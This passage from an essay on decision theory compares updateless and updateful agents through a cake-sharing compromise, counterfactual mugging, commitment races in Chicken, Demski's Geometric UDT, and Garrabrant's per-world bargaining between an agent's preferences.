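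A more abstract description also doesn't settle which compromise agent 1 should keep. Finnveden's procedure recommends a plan only if each party expects to gain from it. It can recommend the early compromise if the agents use their day-one beliefs, but not if they use their day-two beliefs, because agent 1 then expects to lose. With the day-two beliefs, it can recommend the late compromise if the link between the actual agents is strong enough. Agents who follow the procedure therefore still need a separate reason to use their earlier beliefs.

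### When both parties expect to win

If the parties disagree about the facts, they can both expect to win. Suppose agent 1 thinks strawberry is 70 percent likely and agent 2 thinks vanilla is 70 percent likely. Each expects 3.08 from the early compromise, 2.04 from the late one and 1.7 without a compromise. Each also needs to influence the other by only 18 percentage points, because it thinks it will probably never have to make a sacrifice.

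In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what efficient agreements between such parties look like. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, while Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

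No fixed pair of weights on their utilities would produce this plan. If the weights are fairly even, the robot always splits the cake, and if they are very uneven, it always favours the same person. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, judged by each party's own beliefs, only if the weights change with the evidence. After the robot has observed $o$, it must maximize

$$w_1 P_1(o)\,E_1[u_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\,E_2[u_2 \mid o],$$

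where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights at the start, and $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the probabilities the parties gave to that observation, given the robot's past actions. The party who predicted the evidence better gains weight. With equal weights at the start, a red cake makes Alice's utility count nine times as much as Bob's, so the robot gives her all of it.

If the parties share the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as they do in the early compromise. If their beliefs differ, their agreement also includes a bet. The agreement is not yet efficient if there is another bet that both parties would want to make and the robot could settle.

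When the cake is red, Bob gets nothing, although he would have had 20 if they had agreed to split it. He lost under terms he had every reason to accept, given what he believed. His position differs from agent 1's only in that he has evidence that his probabilities were poor, whereas agent 1 can still think that its even odds on day one were reasonable and that it was unlucky. This makes it harder for Bob to accept that his probabilities should guide him now. If he keeps the agreement because it looked best under his prior, he has to defer to a prior he no longer trusts.

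Critch's robot divides the cake, so Bob cannot back out. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, suggests that making such bets explicit could help negotiators reach agreement, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets are settled. Distant parties have no such robot, so each has to rely on the link between its own willingness to keep its side and the other's.

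That link may be hard to combine with a bet. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. Two agents who reason alike would usually draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, so if they disagree, they have probably seen different evidence. When they learn of the disagreement, each then has reason to move towards the other's view. If Alice and Bob both came to think that red and green were equally likely, the bet would be worth only 15 to each, and they would prefer to split the cake.

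## Updating on some facts but not others

Unlike Bob, who can blame a poor prior, agent 1 can blame only bad luck. Several writers have looked for a rule that would let an agent abandon a bad prior without also abandoning every bargain it loses. Others have tried to limit which facts, or which of the agent's concerns, an earlier plan can govern. Some of these proposals would release agent 1 from the early compromise, but others would still have it send its vanilla.

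### Paying every week

In one of Demski's examples, Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging every week, based on a single coin toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for another $100 each week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An updateless agent that pays once will keep paying forever, because each week adds the same possible loss and gain at the same even odds. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 to benefit a world it has always known isn't the actual one. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time would feel foolish by then, perhaps even more so if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

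The cake agents would be in the same position if the flavour were chosen once and the machine then ran every day for a year. If the flavour were vanilla, agent 1 would give up 365 units of cake, and the argument for sending the last unit would be just as good as for sending the first.

Repetition doesn't really add a new objection, though. Readers pointed out to Demski that a series of muggings on one coin is much like a single mugging with higher stakes, so someone who thinks the first payment is rational has no obvious reason to refuse the later ones. He conceded that the example would mainly persuade people who already shared his doubts.

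Demski thought another example made the point better. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent will refuse Omega even after it sees that it is on Earth and that no lizards are coming. Dai replied that updating doesn't protect an agent from strange beliefs either, since it might avoid apples all its life in case a god rewards this after death. But an updateful agent can at least ignore the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth. Demski worries that agents need a broad prior in order to learn, and that a broad prior includes many worlds like the lizards' one. Their influence might cancel out if as many lizards punished refusal as rewarded it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted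 that everything would cancel.

He considers, without fully endorsing, a condition that the agent should always choose as an updateless agent would with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that this earlier time should keep moving forward. Every fact then counts eventually. Suppose both cake agents follow such a rule, their machine makes vanilla for twelve days, and they switch from the early to the late compromise after two. Agent 1 gets nothing for two days and 1.2 a day for ten, for a total of 12, the same as without a compromise. If they switch any later, agent 1 ends up worse off than without one. In Oesterheld's example, the agents press their buttons only once, so any delay longer than a day means that agent 1 has to send its cake.

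### Learning without losing one's position

This condition doesn't specify how long an agent should wait. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no general answer exists, because agents benefit from basing their choices on what they learn but can also lose by it. His main case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only it swerves, and −10 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash. But if the other driver knows this, it will drive on, and the one who waited will have to swerve and get −1.

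Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit early. If a driver expects −1 from waiting, committing is better as long as the chance that the other has also committed is below 10 percent. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5 percent will both commit, expecting −0.5, and both will get −10.

Daniel Kokotajlo set out this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. In his account, the race depends less on clock time than on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits. Thinking about what the other will probably do can hurt an agent as much as watching it, so agents have an incentive to commit before they have thought much. Becoming updateless commits an agent on a great many matters at once. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself.

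Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information. He thought commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, one insists on $6, and the other thinks $5 is fair. The second player can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it gains nothing by making the demand early.

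This works against a player who made the demand because it expected to profit. It works less well against one who has already committed and will not reconsider, or who sincerely thinks that $6 is fair. Both players then get nothing at least one time in six, though that is much milder than a crash. Dai said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had described properties a solution should have but had not derived one from first principles.

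Soto accepted that updateless agents can learn freely, but replied that the difficulty is deciding in advance which actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and they may crash as a result. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

The cake agents have an unusually easy version of this decision. On day one, they already know they want the flavour to determine where the cake goes but not how much each agent's utility counts. Soto's argument therefore doesn't release agent 1. It applies more to agents who don't know what they will learn, and who might commit to equal weights before noticing something that should have changed their minds.

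### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Kollin deal with this kind of oversight. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before conceiving of everything that matters. An open-minded agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. It works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the outset had it known of that possibility, then follows the policy that is best under those probabilities. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent doesn't raise the probability of whatever it has just seen.

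The main example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy and dares only if she would swerve in response, while a crazy predictor dares regardless. The payoffs are the same as for the two drivers above, and Alice has to choose between two policies.

| Prior probability of a crazy predictor | Always dare | Swerve if the predictor dares |
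|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/20 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1/2 | −5 | −1 |

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares. She then thinks of crazy predictors for the first time. If she concludes that she should have given them a probability of 1/2 from the start, she swerves. If she concludes that 1/20 would have been right, always daring is still the better policy, so she dares and crashes. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because she would consider only the fact that the predictor has dared.

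Open-mindedness can let others exploit Alice. If she would swerve after thinking of crazy predictors, a normal predictor can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, but she would have got 0 if she had refused to revise her plan. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to the old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent this way. They prefer the exploitable version because the other version can require Alice to crash even when she thinks that crazy predictors are common.

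Agent 1 had already considered on day one that the machine might make vanilla and had given this a probability of one half, so when it hears that the machine does make vanilla, it has nothing to revise and must still send its cake. Suppose instead that it now occurs to agent 1 for the first time that some machines belong to dairies that stock only vanilla. It decides that it should have given a probability of *d* to the machine belonging to such a dairy, with even odds otherwise. The prior probability of strawberry then falls to (1 − *d*)/2. If *d* is above 25 percent, agent 1 would have preferred the late compromise, and if *d* is above about 41 percent, it would have preferred no compromise to the early one.

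If agent 1 looks for dairies only after hearing bad news, it is superrationalizing, since agent 2 would presumably have done the same with strawberry. To search honestly, agent 1 would have to look equally hard for possibilities that make the bargain more attractive.

Demski defends a broader kind of revision, in which agents also learn which prior they should have been using. He imagines an AI that is unsure which of two priors its designers would endorse, one of which would lead it to disaster. The AI should find out which one they would endorse, even if it is updateless about other things. Bob might use this argument, since the red cake suggests that his confidence in green was misplaced. Agent 1 can't if it still thinks that even odds were right. Soto doubts that agents can always tell safe updates from harmful ones, because somebody might also punish an agent for learning which prior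 to endorse. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the resulting theory would still give sensible results if it did.

### What one works out and what one sees

One reader of Soto's argument proposed that agents should update on their own calculations but remain updateless about observations. The drivers in a commitment race could then think as long as they liked, and agents could still pay Omega when the mugging depended on a coin, though they would refuse if it depended on a digit of pi they had worked out. The reader was willing to accept this, since such muggings seem rare. Soto replied that philosophers have long disputed whether a sharp line separates what we know by reasoning from what we know by observation. He also worried that other agents might still see an advantage in committing before doing their calculations.

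Under the proposal, agent 1's instructions depend on how the manufacturer chose the flavour. If the manufacturer tossed a coin, agent 1 has only observed the result, so it keeps the early compromise and sends its cake. If the manufacturer used a distant digit of pi, agent 1 is bound by the compromise while it has only read "vanilla" on the machine. Once it calculates the digit, it treats vanilla as having always been certain, so the early compromise has no value to it.

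The proposal was attractive because it seemed to remove any reason to avoid thinking, but the cake agents would have one here. If both are going to calculate the digit, they will have to settle for the late compromise, so each would give up as much as 0.4 in advance to make the calculation impossible.

### Concern for oneself and concern for others

Another approach divides the agent's concerns instead of its evidence. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three kinds of selfish agent. The first cares only about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed description of itself built into its goals. The third starts out caring about everyone, but after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Dai points out that the first and third agents refuse to pay Omega, since they no longer care about what happens on heads.

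These two designs are unstable. In the discussion below the post, Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before being copied, the egoist hopes this copy will choose the two units, but afterwards the copy will take the one unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values while it can. An agent of the third design would freeze its current values, but Dai thinks a person might see the narrowing of her concern as a mistake and try to undo it. If she undid it completely, she would no longer be selfish.

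Dai has also suggested that an agent might be partly updateless. It could care somewhat less about worlds that its observations rule out, or it could update its concern for itself but not its concern for others. To illustrate, he changes the stakes in Omega's game to $101 and $100. A fully updateless agent still pays, but an agent that cares slightly less about the other world refuses.

Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent gives to a ruled-out world relative to the actual one. The agent pays only if $\delta$ is above 100/101 (about 0.99) in Dai's version, but 0.01 is enough in Nesov's original. With the early compromise, agent 1 gets 1 unit less under vanilla than with no compromise, but would have got 2.4 more under strawberry, so the early compromise is better if $\delta$ is above 0.42. Compared with the late compromise, agent 1 gets 1.2 less and would have got 2 more, so $\delta$ must be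 above 0.6. Agent 1 could therefore be updateless to a considerable degree and still decline the early compromise.

If only concern for others is updateless, whether an agent sends its cake depends on who would eat it. An agent that wants cake only for itself has a $\delta$ of 0 and keeps its vanilla. Suppose instead that the agent shares its cake with neighbours, and that their enjoyment accounts for half the value it places on each unit. It still loses 1 unit by sending the vanilla, since both it and its neighbours go without. But it also counts the neighbours' half of the 2.4 units it would have received with strawberry, which is 1.2 and so outweighs the loss. The agent therefore sends its cake if the only alternative is no compromise.

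This division fits a common reaction to these problems: an agent may owe something to others in worlds that might have been, but it owes nothing to its own unrealized selves. But the division doesn't remove the instability, because on day one the self-regarding agent expects 2.2 from the early compromise and would still like to bind itself to it.

### Hypotheses that bargain

Demski (2025) offers a more detailed compromise between updating and not updating in *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory). He begins with a superintelligent machine that has to find out whether people value puppies or rainbows. It considers the two equally likely, and will be able to tell which is right soon after it is switched on. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The other option is worth nothing in each case.

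If each hypothesis concerns only the world where it is true, the best policy is to find out what people want and provide it. But a hypothesis might also give value to what the machine would do in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The table assumes they give both worlds equal weight.

| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
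| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever they don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, an updateless machine always makes rainbows, even in a world where it can see that people want puppies. Demski's solution is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do, so each hypothesis is guaranteed at least what it would have got from such an agent. The machine then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over the fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution:

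$$\max_\pi \prod_i \big(E[U \mid H_i,\pi] - E[U \mid H_i,\pi_0]\big),$$

where $H_i$ is a hypothesis and $\pi_0$ is the fallback policy. Always making rainbows would cost the puppy hypothesis 90 compared with the fallback, so the machine can't choose it.

Because the result is Pareto optimal across the hypotheses, it is also the best policy under some prior. Demski calls this prior the "fair prior", to distinguish it from the "honest prior", which is what the agent actually believed. His agent is still updateless, but it plans with probabilities chosen so that no hypothesis is ignored.

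Demski doesn't discuss the cake machine, but his definitions apply to it if each flavour is a hypothesis. He notes in a footnote that a hypothesis is also nosy if events in its own world depend on what happens in another, so neither hypothesis needs to care about another world for its own sake. If the agents reason alike, the cake that agent 1 would receive with strawberry depends on what it does with vanilla, so its choices with both flavours matter under the strawberry hypothesis.

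Suppose first that the updateful agents would each keep their own cake. Agent 1's fallback is then 1 with vanilla and 2 with strawberry.

| Agent 1's policy | Gain with vanilla | Gain with strawberry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early compromise | −1 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| Late compromise | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.08 |

The rule excludes the early compromise because the vanilla hypothesis would be worse off under it than under the fallback. Letting the agents send their cake only some of the time doesn't change the result, because no such plan has a larger product than the late compromise.

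If the agents' choices are linked closely enough, updateful evidential agents will already carry out the late compromise. The fallback values are then 1.2 and 2.4. The early compromise changes these by −1.2 and +2, so the rule excludes it with either fallback.

Agent 1's fair prior also has a simple interpretation. The late compromise is what an ordinary updateless agent would choose if it had thought the chance of its favourite flavour was between 29.4 and 37.5 percent. Agent 1 acts as if vanilla had been likely from the start, and agent 2 acts as if strawberry had been, although both thought the odds were even.

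This protection can greatly lower an agent's expected payoff. With a taste ratio of 10, each agent's expected payoff in advance is 4.4 lower, because the loss with vanilla is still 1 and the rule still excludes the early compromise. An agent following the rule also refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, however much Omega offers, because the tails hypothesis loses $100 and gets nothing back. Applying the rule to every coin toss would therefore give up the benefit of updatelessness in the case that first made it attractive.

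### How to divide the prior

Whether agent 1 has to send its cake under this rule depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Demski developed the rule for uncertainty about values, and he thinks it also applies to uncertainty about which prior is correct. Both differ from uncertainty about how a coin lands when the agent knows the coin is fair. If agent 1 is sure that the two flavours were equally likely, a single hypothesis might cover both outcomes. The agent would then maximize its expected gain, as any updateless agent does, and send its vanilla cake.

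The table gives four ways to divide the same beliefs. In the middle rows, agent 1 gives equal probability to two possible weightings of the manufacturer's coin. Agent 1's overall probability of strawberry is one half in every row.

| Hypotheses | Gains from the early compromise | Gains from the late compromise | Better by Demski's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, covering both flavours | 0.7 | 0.3 | Early |
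| Strawberry 40% likely, or 60% likely | 0.36 and 1.04 | 0.28 and 0.32 | Early |
| Strawberry 10% likely, or 90% likely | −0.66 and 2.06 | 0.22 and 0.38 | Late |
| Vanilla, or strawberry | −1 and 2.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Late |

So the rule doesn't determine whether agent 1 should keep the bargain until someone specifies which uncertainties count. The second row seems close to what Demski intended, since a hypothesis there is a view about the right prior. On that reading, agent 1 could learn about vanilla and still have to send its cake, as long as the early compromise didn't look like a loss in advance under either view of the coin.

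Demski also suggests giving each hypothesis an exponent equal to its probability, which solves a smaller version of the problem. Suppose agent 1 splits the vanilla hypothesis in two according to an irrelevant fact, such as whether it is raining. Without the exponents, vanilla counts twice, and the best plan has the losing agent send its cake only about 96 percent of the time. With the exponents, the two halves together count as much as the original hypothesis. But the exponents don't help decide whether vanilla and strawberry should be separate hypotheses, because merging those two changes which outcomes count as a loss.

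Another difficulty, which one reader pointed out, is that two negative gains have a positive product. If agent 1 splits vanilla according to the weather, the early compromise gives gains of −1, −1 and 2.4. Their product is 2.4, far above the late compromise's 0.016. The rule therefore has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below the fallback before it compares products, as Nash's own version does.

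Demski himself identifies a problem with hypotheses that are exact opposites. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the product of their gains is at best zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer even a policy that would help every other hypothesis. Every product is also zero in the cake example if agent 1 includes the possibility that the machine is broken, because with no cake to send or keep, the gain on that hypothesis is always zero. Leaving out hypotheses that no policy can affect would easily fix this, but opposites are harder to deal with. If an agent considers such a broad range of goals that each has its opposite, no policy can benefit them all. Demski suggests that the agent might then have to satisfy a "winning coalition" that very probably includes the true values.

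The longest exchange below the post was about whether the machine had made a mistake at all. One reader thought that if people care equally about both worlds under both hypotheses, the machine should make rainbows, because rainbows are worth more. Demski answered that this would be right if people wanted an even mixture of puppies and rainbows. But if they want one of the two and don't know which, he said, always making rainbows might be an avoidable catastrophe. The reader replied that the assumption of nosiness removes this distinction, since people who value either thing would be just as happy to impose it on worlds where they valued the other. Demski partly accepted the point but defended his rule as better when judged by people's true values, whatever those turn out to be.

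That is a guarantee only relative to the updateful policy, since his rule does worse than always making rainbows if people value rainbows. The choice is between a higher average and a guaranteed minimum, and the case for the minimum is stronger when the agent might otherwise ignore its own true goals. Agent 1 has no doubt about its goals, since it has always known that it wants cake for itself and likes strawberry more. To justify choosing the minimum, it would have to explain why it should be protected from bad luck with a machine in the same way as from a mistake about what it wants.

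### Preferences that stop at one world

Scott Garrabrant gives a reason that might apply to agent 1. He imagines someone who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. She could find herself in any of five worlds, and an hour of her work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If her two sides bargain, each acting as a single party across all five worlds, and the world-saving side counts double, the Nash solution is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three.

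Garrabrant thinks this mistreats the part of her that wants to play. Her concern for saving the world may extend to every world, but her wish to play video games is a wish to play them here. A version of her that works all day in world 5 gets nothing out of the games another version plays in world 1. He therefore treats the wish to play in each world as a separate party to the compromise and divides the original one-third among these parties. She then spends none of her time working in world 1, 1/2 in world 2, 2/3 in world 3, 3/4 in world 4 and 4/5 in world 5, so she plays for a fifth of the time even in the world where her work matters most.

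Agent 1's wish for cake is also local. If its vanilla and strawberry selves bargained as separate parties, and Garrabrant's method started from zero as it does for the games, the late compromise would again have the highest product, at 1.2 × 2.4 = 2.88, compared with 1 × 2 = 2 without a compromise and 0 × 4.4 = 0 under the early one. Soto's comparison with gamblers also favors the late compromise, because gamblers who stake everything on the best average tend to go broke sooner than those who protect their capital. If each day's result multiplied what an agent had, a single result of zero would leave it with nothing.

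But starting from zero makes the answer depend on what the agent already has. In Demski's example, an agent has $500, Omega will visit once a week for five weeks, and the agent's tails and heads selves bargain over how often to pay.

| Payments on tails | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
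| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This matches the feeling that one should accept some but not all of Omega's offers. If the fallback were to refuse every time, as in *Geometric UDT*, the tails self would start with $500 to protect and the agent would never pay.

A reserve can bring back the harmful compromise in the same way. Suppose each cake agent already has food worth 5 units of utility, whatever the machine makes. The products are now 6 × 7 = 42 without a compromise, 5 × 9.4 = 47 under the early one and 6.2 × 7.4 = 45.88 under the late one. Agent 1 should send its vanilla after all, because losing 1 unit matters less when it has 5 others in reserve. The early compromise has the larger product whenever the reserve is worth more than 3.6 units.

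A defender of the early compromise can also question whether agent 1's two selves are separate parties. On day one, a single agent preferred the early compromise, and its utilities were supposed to reflect any dislike of risk. Garrabrant replies, in effect, that an agent is already a coalition before it knows which world it is in. He thinks the part of him that likes games, if it chose before knowing his world, would prefer equal play in every world to a larger total concentrated in a few. An agent with that preference would not have valued the early compromise at 2.2 on day one, so it would have had no harmful bargain to keep.
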